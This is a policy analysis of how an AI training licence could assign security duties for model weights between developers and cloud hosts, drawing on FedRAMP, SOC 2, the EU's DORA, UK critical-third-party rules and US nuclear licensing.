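FedRAMP's old process, Rev5, will overlap with the new one, 20x, for several years. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the last date for new Rev5 applications, and existing Rev5 certifications will remain valid until at least the end of 2028. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification in Class C on 2 November 2026. Class D, the highest, was still in development, and FedRAMP had published draft requirements for a pilot in October. A training licence that required FedRAMP's strictest level in December 2026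 would still have to rely on Rev5.

The new rules also change Rev5 itself, mostly from January 2027. The table compares the old and new practices and gives the likely effect on a reviewer concerned with model weights.

| Subject | Earlier practice | 2026 rules | Effect on a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A written security plan in Word and Excel templates | A record of the host's actual security decisions, in machine-readable files | Easier to compare hosts and spot changes |
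| Updates | Monthly scans and a yearly assessment | Quarterly reports, notice of significant changes and a wider search for weaknesses | Fresher evidence |
| Exact settings | FedRAMP specified many of them | The host chooses most of them | The certificate reveals less about the settings |
| Suppliers | Controls inherited only from authorised services | The host documents how and why it uses each relevant supplier, and how it limits the risk | Easier to trace a chain of hosts |

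The supplier rule would help with a company like Fireworks AI, whose outside cloud provider has not been named publicly. Since November, FedRAMP's public Marketplace has listed the outside resources in each service's assessment, along with how the service uses them and whether they have their own FedRAMP certification. A reviewer could use a similar register to find out who owns the building and who runs the network.

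But the register depends on what the host judges relevant. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the host identifies the resources that are likely to handle government data or affect its security, and the assessment covers those. According to Schellman, an audit firm, FedRAMP left this decision to companies because years of debate had not settled where the boundary should lie. For a training run, the developer and host would have to apply the same test to model weights, because a backup system that holds no government data could still contain a checkpoint.

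Some training sites might not qualify for FedRAMP. The *CSP Authorization Playbook*, an older FedRAMP guide, describes the scheme as covering services that several customers share and that hold government data. A cluster that Oracle runs for OpenAI alone would fit that description poorly. A reviewer could use FedRAMP's method for such a site, but might not be able to ask for a FedRAMP certificate.

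### Two ways to treat the host in a SOC 2 report

Private companies more often ask for a SOC 2 report, which follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The two schemes may come to overlap, because the proposals described in Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* (2026) included counting a Type 2 report towards FedRAMP's lowest level.

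When a developer orders a SOC 2 report on its training operation, its management chooses how the report will treat the cloud host. The AICPA's term for the host is "subservice organization", which the audit firm Linford & Company describes as any outside company that helps deliver a key part of the service.

Under the carve-out method, the auditor describes what the host does but doesn't test the host's controls. Anyone who wants to know about them has to read the host's own report. Schellman says most of its clients choose this method because their subcontractors already have reports that customers can review.

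Under the inclusive method, the same auditor tests both companies and gives one opinion covering both. The host's management must provide a description of its system and a written assertion about its controls. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* adds that the host must sign a representation letter confirming to the auditor that the information it provided is accurate and complete. Schellman says few companies choose the inclusive method.

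Schneider Downs recommends considering the inclusive method when a host has no suitable report and agrees to an examination. The method also suits cases where the host does so much of the work that a report excluding it would be of limited use, as in most frontier training on rented machines. Competition may explain some of hosts' reluctance to be examined, since a host that also trains its own models might not want a rival's auditor testing its systems.

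A company can also mix the methods. At the Nueces County site, Anthropic might carve out Lambda if Lambda had a good report covering the site, and include the building's operator if the operator had no such report.

The carve-out method resembles certifying the host separately, because the applicant's examiner relies on somebody else's examination of the host. But it is weaker in that it doesn't guarantee the host has passed an examination, which a host licence would require. A reviewer who accepted the developer's carve-out report without obtaining the host's own report would have no tested evidence about the guards.

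SOC 2's inclusive method resembles a licence application with co-applicants. Both companies describe their controls, sign an assertion about them and submit to the same examiner. The host's signature matters because, if its assertion were false, the reviewer could hold the host to its own words rather than rely on the developer's account of them. Under a licence, an official body could also penalise either company, which a SOC 2 auditor cannot do.

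The AICPA's "cybersecurity risk management examination", which is separate from SOC 2, also has an equivalent of the sole applicant. According to a comparison of the two examinations published by the Department of Labor (2022), a company's management is responsible for every control in its security programme, including those that another company performs, so the description must cover the host's controls too. This prevents the applicant from leaving the host out, but doesn't give the applicant any new power to inspect it.

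### Controls that each side assumes the other operates

A host can't keep a customer's data safe if the customer gives passwords to strangers, so SOC 2 reports list "complementary user entity controls", which customers must operate for the host's own controls to be effective. A carve-out report must also list "complementary subservice organization controls", which the company expects its subcontractor to operate. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* stresses that the company must disclose these subcontractor controls, but the auditor does not test them.

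The table shows how the developer's and host's reports might fit together for the hypothetical training run.

| Control | Developer's report | Host's report | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy failed drives | Expects the host to do it | Describes how the host does it | Host's auditor |
| Remove the accounts of staff who leave | Describes how the developer does it | Expects customers to do it | Developer's auditor |
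| Erase old checkpoints from backups | Expects the host to do it | Expects customers to do it | Nobody |

Both auditors could correctly give a favourable opinion on the controls they examined while the backups still contained copies of the weights that the developer believed it had deleted.

A reviewer could find this gap from the documents alone by checking that each company's auditor tested every control the other company relies on. Vague wording makes this harder. If the host's report says only that customers are responsible for "managing their data", a developer may not realise that this includes the host's backups. The reviewer could ask both companies to sign a single responsibility matrix before the run.

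The inclusive method should reveal the gap sooner because one auditor sees both companies' descriptions. However, the companies and the auditor could all still overlook a backup system.

### Weaknesses of relying on certificates

#### Old evidence

A Type 2 report describes a period that has ended. If a host's report covers the year to September 2026 and a developer trains there from March to May 2027, none of the auditor's tests took place during the run. The host can send a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since September, but this is management's claim, which the auditor has not tested. The next report will cover the period of the run but will arrive months after a thief could have taken the weights.

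In its report on the Microsoft intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that FedRAMP create a process for special reviews of approved services after especially serious incidents. Without such a process, a service can keep its approval even after an incident casts doubt on the assessment behind it.

Defenders of certificates can argue that several years of clean reports show a company's habits, which a single inspection before a training run would not. FedRAMP's quarterly reports also leave less time between updates. The reviewer could accept the yearly report for controls that change slowly, such as how the host vets its guards, and require current evidence on firmware and outgoing traffic.

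#### The wrong service or site

A valid certificate may not cover the part of a system that matters, just as AWS's audit reports did not cover Capital One's firewall. A host with 20 certified data centres might train a customer's model in a new one that opened after the auditor's last visit. Even when a service is within the certificate's scope, the customer may have to switch on the right settings. Google tells CMMC customers that the controls they inherit may not match their requirements unless they select a particular data boundary.

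A description can also omit the detail a reviewer would most want to know. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" supervised the engineers but often lacked the technical skill to judge what they were doing. ProPublica later reported that the security plan Microsoft gave the department described escorted access but did not mention China or foreign engineers. Microsoft said it had disclosed its use of escorts to the government, and it stopped using engineers in China for these systems.

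Supervised maintenance is one of the controls that Google's customers inherit outright. If a developer wrote only "inherited" next to it, a reviewer would not learn who the technicians were, where they worked or whether their supervisors understood the work. For controls like this, the reviewer should ask for those facts even when the host has a certificate.

FedRAMP reasonably argues for keeping assessments narrow because assessors should not waste time on components that can't affect the customer's data. The difficulty is that the host decides which components those are. A reviewer could leave that decision with the host but have an assessor look for copies of the weights outside the boundary.

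#### Assessors whom the host pays

Under both schemes, the company normally chooses and pays its own assessor. A strict assessor may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a favorable report is due to a well-run company or a lenient assessor.

FedRAMP accepts evidence only from assessors it recognises. It collects declarations about their foreign ownership, and an assessor that loses its recognition twice can't get it back. Under FedRAMP's guidance, assessors may discuss evidence and offer advice, but must keep enough distance to challenge the claims of the company they assess and report disagreements plainly. Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports face professional discipline and peer review.

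These rules probably deter outright fraud better than they deter generous readings of weak evidence. For a training licence, the host could pay the reviewer a fee, and the reviewer would choose the assessor. The reviewer could also repeat a few randomly chosen tests itself. For example, if the host's report said that a door alarm brings a guard within 15 minutes, the reviewer could open the door and time the response.

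#### Attackers the standards did not anticipate

Microsoft's cloud had passed FedRAMP assessments before the 2023 intrusion, but passing them did not keep out a capable state-backed group. This doesn't make the assessments useless.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about single-tenant data centres that train frontier models. It compares their needs with widely used standards, including SOC 2 and the catalogue behind FedRAMP. The standards were not written for such sites, which attract attacks from well-resourced states and sophisticated insiders. A host could satisfy every requirement and still fall short of SL4 on RAND's scale.

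The Foundation still considers many of the existing controls essential. It recommends starting with the government's high-impact controls and adding requirements for AI training, rather than writing a new standard from scratch. Attackers who can exploit a basic weakness don't need an advanced attack, so ordinary certifications remain useful at every security level.

The withdrawn diffusion rule took the same approach, adding its own conditions on weight storage to FedRAMP High.

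## Bank supervision and the cloud: the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

European banks must keep the right to inspect their cloud hosts, even when a certificate spares them the work of doing so, and a public body can now inspect the most important hosts as well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied since January 2025 to about 22,000 companies, including banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies.

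DORA exists mainly to keep financial services running. It also covers data confidentiality, but many of its rules are written for outages, and some are poorly suited to the theft of model weights.

### Why banks struggled to audit their hosts

A very large cloud company sells a standard service to so many customers that losing one bank would hardly affect its revenue. The EU's lawmakers found that financial companies often struggled to negotiate terms that fitted their legal duties. Some could not enforce the audit rights in their contracts. Many contracts also gave the customer too little information to track what the provider subcontracted.

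The cloud provider has some good reasons to resist separate audits by each bank. If 200 banks each sent auditors for a week, one after another, the audits would take almost four years. Each visit would also bring outsiders close to other customers' data.

DORA makes the important contract terms compulsory. Every bank in the EU has to ask for the same minimum, so a provider that wants to run a bank's critical systems can't favour banks that ask for less. Formally, a small savings bank gets the same access as a large one.

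### What the bank must do

Under the Act, a bank remains "fully responsible" for its legal duties at all times, no matter what it has outsourced. An American regulator took the same view when it fined Capital One rather than AWS.

Each bank must keep a register of all its contracts for digital services, mark those that support a critical or important function, and give its supervisor the full register on request. It must also tell the supervisor in good time when it plans a new contract for such a function. Before signing, it must check for conflicts of interest and consider whether it could replace the provider.

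The table lists some of the compulsory contract terms, each with a possible equivalent for a training run. The terms on audits, testing and exit apply only to services that support critical or important functions.

| Subject | What the bank's contract must contain | Possible equivalent in a hosting contract |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The countries or regions where the provider works and stores data, with notice before a change | Every site that holds weights or checkpoints |
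| Subcontracting | Whether the provider may pass on important work, and on what conditions | The names of the landlord, the guard company and the repair contractors |
| Audits | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit for the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor | The same rights for the developer and the reviewer |
| Incidents | Help from the provider, free or at a price fixed beforehand | Raw alerts and traffic records, sent as they appear |
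| Testing | The provider's cooperation in simulated attacks on the bank | An attempt to copy out a harmless file the size of the weights |
| Exit | A transition period in which the provider keeps the service going | Return or destruction of every checkpoint |

DORA allows an exception to the audit right when an inspection would affect other customers' rights. The bank and provider can then agree on another form of assurance. A host could use this exception to offer its certificates in place of a visit. A single-tenant cluster has no other customers on its machines, so a training licence could make the exception much narrower.

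#### Sharing an audit

DORA also lets a bank rely on a "pool of auditors", provided they have the skills to audit a complex service. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing describe the usual arrangement, in which several customers of one provider organise an audit together.

Suppose 30 banks would each pay €300,000 to audit the same host, €9 million in total. A joint audit might be three times as thorough as any one of those audits and cost €900,000, or €30,000 per bank. The host would deal with only one audit team, and turning that team away would upset 30 customers at once. But a joint audit mostly covers what the customers have in common, so each bank still has to check its own settings.

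### The first list of critical providers

Only providers deemed critical come under EU-level oversight, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly decide which providers qualify. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a statement from ESMA, the markets authority, describes how the authorities made the first list. They collected the banks' registers, assessed the providers with national supervisors, and let each candidate respond before deciding.

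The law gives them four criteria:

- how much damage a large failure at the provider would do to financial services
- how important the financial companies that rely on it are
- how far they rely on it, directly or through subcontractors, for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace.

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), published on 18 November, names 19 providers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are listed through European subsidiaries. The others include IBM and SAP, telecoms companies such as Orange, consultancies such as Accenture, and suppliers of financial data such as Bloomberg. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the list also covers data-centre providers. These are Equinix and Interxion, which rent out space in their buildings.

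The two landlords matter for licensing because an overseer with powers like those DORA grants could question whichever company employs the guards at Nueces County, without first going through Lambda.

DORA's criteria would not suit a training licence, because they measure a provider's importance to finance. CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe are not on the list for that reason. A criterion based on the number of customers would also miss the Abilene campus, which mainly serves OpenAI. A reviewer would do better to select hosts by the models they hold.

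A "critical" designation under DORA means that banks depend heavily on a provider, not that regulators have approved it. The provider doesn't have to meet a standard before it serves banks, which is the main difference between DORA and a scheme that certifies hosts separately.

### What the lead overseer can demand

Each critical provider answers to a lead overseer, which is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the customers that hold the largest share of assets. A joint team with staff from national supervisors assists the overseer.

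The lead overseer can demand contracts, security audits, incident reports and information about subcontractors. It can summon the provider's representatives and request records of data traffic. Its inspectors can enter business premises, unannounced if a warning would defeat the purpose. The assessment specifically includes the physical security of data centres. Providers pay for the oversight through fees in proportion to their turnover, so the overseer, unlike a SOC 2 auditor, doesn't depend on the host to hire it again.

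These powers are weaker outside the EU, where an inspection needs the provider's consent and the other country's authorities must not object. If the inspection can't go ahead, the overseer works from the documents it has. A provider based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of designation, or banks have to stop using it, but the subsidiary doesn't have to hold the data or run the machines. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) warned in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes European subsidiaries.

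#### The penalty for refusing to cooperate

If a provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer must give it at least 30 days to comply. If the provider still does not comply, the overseer imposes a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months.

A host with an annual turnover of €100 billion has an average daily turnover of about €274 million. The penalty is at most 1% of that, or €2.74 million a day, which adds up to about €499 million over 182 days. For any host, the maximum is about 0.5% of annual turnover, compared with 3% for a developer that breaks the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. The amount would be smaller still if "the provider" meant only the European subsidiary named on the list.

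A host with something serious to hide might prefer to pay the penalty, so the overseer must also warn it that supervisors may require banks to end their contracts with the host.

### Recommendations to the host, orders to the bank

The daily penalty covers information, inspections and progress reports, but not the overseer's actual conclusions. If inspectors find that a host vets its technicians poorly, the overseer can only recommend that it improve. Enforcement then runs through the banks:

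1. The overseer has three months after an inspection to adopt its recommendations.
2. The provider has 60 days to say that it will follow them or to explain why not. If it doesn't reply, or its explanation is inadequate, the overseer normally names it in public.
3. National supervisors tell the affected banks about the risks, and each bank has to take them into account.
4. If a bank does too little, its supervisor warns it that an order may follow within 60 days.
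5. As a last resort, the supervisor orders the bank to suspend its use of the service until someone has dealt with the risk. If necessary, it can require the bank to end the contract.

The final order is probably DORA's strongest enforcement tool, since a host that ignores a recommendation could lose many customers at once. But the order is addressed to the bank, whose only fault may be having chosen a host that ignores recommendations.

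It is also slow. Steps 1, 2 and 4 would last about 210 days if the overseer, the host and the supervisor each took all the time allowed, and the supervisor must then give the bank time to adjust. That may be tolerable for a banking service that runs for years, but a 90-day training run would have finished before the host's reply was due.

Supervisors also have to consider whether suspension would disrupt the bank's own services. If a large bank's payment system depends on one cloud, suspension could harm its customers more than the weakness would. The host knows that a threat of suspension is not very credible when carrying it out would hurt the public.

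### Oversight in 2026

The first full year of oversight brought inspection teams, new contracts and a lot of data, but little public evidence that hosts had become safer. According to Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, joint examination teams were at work by spring. Banks were also renegotiating their contracts, because completing the registers had exposed gaps in those contracts. By then, the compulsory contract terms may have had more effect than the overseers.

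In June the three authorities published their first report on major technology incidents, covering 2025. Financial companies reported 3,383 incidents, a third of them with effects across borders, according to the National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA*. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* adds that about 29% began with a failure at an outside provider, which is roughly 980 incidents. Only about 10% of all incidents concerned cybersecurity. The figures are a good argument for watching providers, but they offer almost no evidence of how well DORA prevents theft.

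On 31 July the authorities issued a statement on the risks of frontier AI. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, the authorities told banks to strengthen their defences but put no new legal duties on the banks' suppliers. An AI developer that sells to banks is one of those suppliers, so DORA applies to it as a supplier to banks, not as a cloud company's customer.

In November the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, announced a targeted review of how much they depend on cloud companies (ECB, *Supervisory priorities 2027-29*, 2026). The ECB will also continue inspecting how banks manage their providers, according to Libnanews' *Banks*.

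Public reports do not seem to mention any daily penalty or suspension order so far. DORA requires overseers to publish penalties in most cases, so there may have been no penalties. The lack of published recommendations is much weaker evidence that none were issued, because the overseer sends those to the provider and the bank supervisors.

### The UK's version

The UK has a similar regime that places firmer duties on the provider. The Treasury designates critical providers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them together. The rules date from January 2025 but applied to no provider until the Treasury made its first designations, which GRIP's *UK financial regulators begin overseeing critical third parties* reported in July 2026.

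Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system* lists subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. The first three subsidiaries are also on the EU's list. The UK's list contains no data-centre landlords. All four companies must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for financial firms. UK regulators can enforce these rules against the provider itself, whereas the EU's overseer has to rely on the banks if a provider doesn't follow a recommendation.

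The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) and UK regulators have agreed to share information and help with each other's inspections, under non-binding terms described in Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. For an inspection in the UK, the EU authorities typically give three to six weeks' notice and need the provider's consent. That much notice is reasonable for a planned visit, but after a suspected theft of model weights, the thief could have copied the weights and removed the traces long before the inspectors arrived.

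### Audit rights for a training licence

A licensing authority could copy DORA's approach by refusing to license a developer unless its hosting contract lets the reviewer inspect the site, read the logs and repeat tests. The host would not need a licence, and a national legislature would not need to regulate data centres first.

The contract would have to bind every company in the chain. Otherwise, inspectors at Nueces County could read Lambda's records, but the building's operator could refuse them entry. The law governing each contract also determines whether an outsider such as the reviewer can enforce it. The licence should require each contract to grant the reviewer this right expressly, or the reviewer would have to ask the developer to sue its own host.

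A frontier developer has more bargaining power than a small bank. A developer that fills an entire campus is the host's main source of income there, and can probably insist on audit rights before it signs. Its position weakens once the training run has started, or when chips are so scarce that the host could easily rent them to somebody else.

The developer may also not want to inspect thoroughly, because finding a serious weakness could delay its own run and it would be responsible under the licence for the result. The reviewer's own right to inspect is therefore more valuable than the developer's.

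Pooled audits would help at the largest clouds, but they aren't possible at a site with only one customer. Four developers with the same host could share one examination of the host's staff vetting and firmware process, with the reviewer choosing the auditor. Because the developers are competitors, the auditor should report only on controls they share.

### When a run cannot move

DORA requires a bank to have a tested plan for leaving its provider, with an alternative ready. A training run usually has one host. A developer that lost its host would need another 16,000 or so suitable GPUs at short notice, and a cluster of that size is unlikely to be available. If the new host used different chips, such as Google's instead of Nvidia's, engineers would have to adapt and retest the training software. The reviewer would also have to examine the new site. An order to leave the host would therefore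 stop the run, possibly for months.

Moving the files is the easy part. At 10 gigabits per second, the 2-terabyte weights in the earlier example take about 27 minutes to transfer, and a full checkpoint takes a few hours.

Unlike a bank, a training run can stop without cutting the public off from a service. The developer saves a checkpoint and loses time and rent. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU per hour, the 16,000 GPUs would cost about $1.15 million a day, or $35 million for a month's pause, which would be painful but small beside a frontier developer's total computing bill. So a reviewer could threaten to suspend a run more credibly than a bank supervisor could threaten to suspend a payment system.

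The pause must also secure the weights, which would still be in the host's storage after the computing stops. DORA's transition period keeps the old provider working while the bank moves, which is the wrong priority if the host itself is the danger. The developer should first withdraw the keys and move an encrypted checkpoint to a place the reviewer has already approved. The host should then erase its copies and preserve its logs.

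Reserving a second cluster for every run could nearly double the run's cost, so few developers would accept that condition. Secure storage for some tens of terabytes is cheap, so a licence could require that instead and leave the developer to bear the risk that its run stops.

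## Nuclear licences: owner, operator and supplier

Under DORA, the overseer of a critical cloud provider can only recommend improvements, and any binding order goes to the bank using the provider. If a developer and its host applied jointly for a training licence, the reviewer could give orders to both. AI regulation has little direct precedent for co-applicants, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long put several organisations on one reactor licence.

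At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for example, the NRC's *Combined License, Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3*, which took effect in February 2012, covers five organisations. Four own the reactor: the utility Georgia Power, the electricity cooperative Oglethorpe Power, the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia and the city of Dalton. The fifth, Southern Nuclear, builds and runs the plant for the owners and filed the application for all of them.

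### What each licensee answers for

| Subject | Southern Nuclear | The four owners |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor | May build, possess and operate it | May possess it but not operate it |
| Technical competence | NRC found it qualified | No finding |
| Ability to pay | NRC assessed it together with the owners | NRC assessed them together with Southern Nuclear |
| Nuclear law, NRC rules and orders | Must comply | Must comply |
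| Tests, reports and other detailed conditions | Must carry them out | No direct duty |
| Cover for public liability claims | Must maintain it | Must maintain it |

The Vogtle licence therefore gives Southern Nuclear nearly all the operating duties. If it loaded fuel before finishing the required tests, it alone would breach that condition. Dalton owns only 1.6% of the plant and could hardly supervise a reactor. But because Dalton is a licensee, the NRC can give it orders without relying on Dalton's contract with Southern Nuclear.

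The owners' position, "possess but not operate", would suit investors such as Macquarie and GIC, which will own some of the sites that Anthropic rents. It would not suit Lambda at Nueces County, because a cloud host repairs the machines and runs the network while the developer runs the training software. A training run on rented machines therefore has two operators, and a joint training licence would have to divide the operating conditions between them, which the Vogtle licence did not have to do.

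#### Permission in stages

The licence did not let Southern Nuclear start the reactor immediately. It set out these stages:

1. Southern Nuclear completes a first set of tests, checks the results and notifies the NRC.
2. The NRC decides whether the plant meets every acceptance criterion in the licence. If it does, Southern Nuclear may load fuel and run further tests.
3. After another notification, Southern Nuclear may run the reactor at up to 5% of full power.
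4. It may then go up to full power for testing, and after a final notification it may operate normally.

Southern Nuclear had to report any breach of these limits within 24 hours. The NRC's *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022) completed the second stage in August 2022, ten and a half years after the licence took effect.

A training licence could use similar stages over a much shorter period. The host and developer would show that the limit on outgoing traffic worked, and the reviewer would then let training begin. The developer might start with a tenth of the GPUs and move to the whole cluster after notifying the reviewer that a second round of checks had succeeded. The later stages at Vogtle also needed only a notification, and using the same rule here would avoid leaving expensive machines idle while the reviewer made each decision.

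Southern Nuclear also had to put its physical protection programme in place before nuclear material arrived. A licence could similarly require a host to finish vetting its guards and technicians before the developer saved the first checkpoint. After the tests, Southern Nuclear had to report any new information that undermined the results until the NRC made its finding. Under a similar condition, a host that changed its firmware after an inspection would have to tell the reviewer before training began.

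### Changing an owner or an operator

US federal regulations prohibit the transfer of a reactor licence, or any right under it, without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent. The rule (eCFR, *Transfer of licenses*) also covers indirect transfers, such as when another company buys the licensee. The proposed new holder has to show that it is qualified, much as it would for a first licence.

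MEAG's experience shows that even a change among owners can take months. In December 2013 Southern Nuclear, which was to remain the operator, filed an *Application for Order Consenting to Transfers of Licenses* (2013) on MEAG's behalf. The NRC's *Amendment to Facility Combined License* records that Southern Nuclear sent further information ten days later and again in April 2014, 136 days after the application. By 2022 the licence listed three MEAG Power companies in place of MEAG.

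In December 2026 the NRC introduced new timetables for contested licensing hearings, but National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that they do not apply to licence transfers.

Requiring approval for transfers would be useful in AI licensing if a rival developer or a foreign government tried to buy a host during a training run, but it would be a serious obstacle if the developer needed to leave a host after a breach. A 90-day run would have ended before Southern Nuclear sent its April letter. A joint licence would therefore need the pre-approved checkpoint storage suggested earlier, and the reviewer could decide later where training may resume.

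### Delegating the work but not the responsibility

Reactor builders depend on hundreds of other companies for parts, designs and inspections. In 1970 the NRC's predecessor addressed this by adding Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations, which requires a quality-assurance programme for the parts of a plant that matter for safety. The programme consists of planned checks that give good reason to believe each part will work.

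Appendix B lets the applicant have contractors or consultants set up and run all or part of the programme, but the applicant "shall retain responsibility" for it, according to the text on CustomsMobile. If a contractor approves a bad weld, the applicant can't use the contract as a defence to the NRC.

A reviewer still has to find out whether the applicant is exercising that responsibility. Under the NRC's *Checklist for Evaluating Acceptance of Quality Assurance Elements*, reviewers look for a description of the major work the applicant has delegated and how it supervises that work, including the supervisors' qualifications and how the applicant decided on their number. A training-licence reviewer could ask a developer the same questions about its host. If the developer had delegated all physical security to Lambda and employed nobody who had ever run a data centre, its promise to supervise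 Lambda would be worth little.

British regulators expect a licensee to be an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise of its own to know what it needs from a contractor, specify it, supervise the work and judge the result. A developer held to this standard would need people who could read a firmware test report and recognise what was missing, though it would not need to employ its host's entire security team.

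The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) gives the licensee the prime responsibility for safety and does not allow the licensee to delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors also have responsibilities, but these do not reduce the licensee's.

These rules support making the developer the sole applicant, or at least the first among co-applicants. They fit hosting less well where the developer cannot act on its expertise. A reactor operator can reject a faulty pump before installing it, but a developer that discovers poor vetting by its host halfway through a training run may have to either accept the risk or stop the run.

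### Suppliers with duties of their own

American nuclear law also puts duties directly on suppliers that hold no licence. eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, or Part 21, applies to companies that supply "basic components" and to their directors and responsible officers. In a nuclear power plant, these components are the parts needed to contain the reactor's coolant, shut the reactor down safely or prevent a serious release of radiation. The term also covers safety-related services such as design, inspection and testing.

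Suppose a company finds that a batch of valves it has sold to a nuclear plant does not meet the specification. It has to act as follows:

1. It evaluates whether the fault could create a substantial safety hazard, within 60 days of documenting the fault. If it needs longer, it sends the NRC an interim report by the same deadline.
2. If it lacks the ability to evaluate the fault, it tells the affected customers within five working days of deciding so.
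3. If the fault is a reportable defect, the company informs a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing the evaluation.
4. The director or officer notifies the NRC within two days and sends a written report within 30 days.

The supplier must also let the NRC inspect its premises and records. The buyer has to state in the contract that Part 21 applies, so the supplier can't claim it didn't know.

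A director or officer who knowingly fails to report can face a civil penalty, and a wilful violation can be a crime. Personal liability may deter concealment better than DORA's penalty on the company, which a large host could treat as a business cost. The NRC took 71 enforcement actions of the more serious kind in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis, but that total combines licensees, non-licensees and individuals, so it is weak evidence of how often suppliers are punished.

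A rule like Part 21 would fix one problem with the EU code and SB 53, neither of which requires a cloud host to report a stolen checkpoint. The host would have to tell the reviewer even if it had no contract with the developer. The deadlines would have to be much shorter, though. Part 21 allows 60 days, then five working days, then two more days, which is about 69 days in total. If a host documented a fault on day 20 of a 90-day run, its notice might not arrive until day 89.

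#### Is a cloud host an ordinary supplier?

Part 21 exempts suppliers of "commercial grade items", meaning items not made specifically as safety components for a nuclear plant. Somebody has to "dedicate" such an item before it goes into a safety role, by identifying the characteristics that matter and verifying them. For a relay, that might involve testing it after delivery and visiting the factory. Whoever dedicates the item takes over the duty to report defects in it.

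A large cloud company could argue that it also sells a standard service. The argument works for some of the host's controls, because a developer could "dedicate" them itself. It can test the limit on outgoing traffic with a harmless file and use attestation to check the firmware.

A test at the start of a contract, however, can't show that the host will properly vet a technician it hires two months later. Part 21 does not treat an item as commercial grade if the buyer can't verify one or more of its critical characteristics. By that reasoning, the host should owe duties directly to the reviewer for guarding a training site and vetting its technicians, even when it sells the same service to everyone.

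#### Inspecting vendors

The NRC inspects vendors mainly because it often approves a new reactor design before the details are complete. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains that vendor inspections then show whether the finished parts meet the requirements the applicant promised to follow. A training-licence reviewer would face the same situation if they approved a run while the data centre was still being built.

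That document is a July 2026 proposal to reduce some of this oversight. An applicant copying a plant that has already been built and operated could choose a different set of quality rules, called Appendix T. It would still have to audit its vendors, but the NRC might no longer need to oversee them, because it would have checked the same parts and manufacturing methods the first time. The public could comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal was probably not yet final in October, when the NRC described a different rule as its first major change to reactor regulations under the current reforms.

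The proposal also makes some sense for AI. A reviewer that has examined a cluster for one training run should not have to inspect every fence again for the next. But the developer's and host's software, the technicians and the attackers' methods may all change between runs. Security measures, unlike a valve that has passed its tests, also face people who may spend months studying how to defeat them. Physical layouts could keep their approval for longer than firmware, access rules and staff lists.

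Inspections also need experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC was losing people unusually fast and that the White House planned to cut nearly 200 more jobs. One commissioner told Congress that the most experienced people were leaving. A new AI regulator would have to compete with the hosts to recruit specialists in data-centre security.

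### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor stays in one place, usually under one operator, for decades. Vogtle's licence lasts 40 years from the NRC's 2022 finding. Lawyers can spend a year negotiating who does what at a reactor, and their agreement may remain useful for much of the licence term. If training runs last 90 days, a host and developer might have to settle the same questions several times a year.

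A large cloud company also serves many customers. Suppose four developers train with the same host, each under its own joint licence. A flaw in the host's login service could put all four training runs in breach of their licences on the same day, even if the developers had done everything right. The reviewer could keep one file on the host's shared systems, but that would move the scheme towards the separate data-centre licence that Microsoft proposed.

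Finally, Southern Nuclear and Georgia Power belong to the same corporate group, so they have little reason to hide problems from each other. But some cloud hosts compete with the AI developers they serve and might refuse to apply for a licence jointly with them.

### The case for co-applicants

A host that applied jointly would sign its own description of its controls, as it would for an inclusive SOC 2 report. If the host promised round-the-clock guards at Nueces County but provided them only on weekdays, the reviewer could act against it directly, without Anthropic first having to prove a breach of contract.

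The host would also have to commit to the settings for that particular run. A general host licence might show that the host's equipment can limit outgoing traffic, but a joint application could record that the host has switched on a limit of 10 megabits per second for the whole cluster. Each company would see the other's entries, so they would be less likely to overlook a control that each assumed the other would operate.

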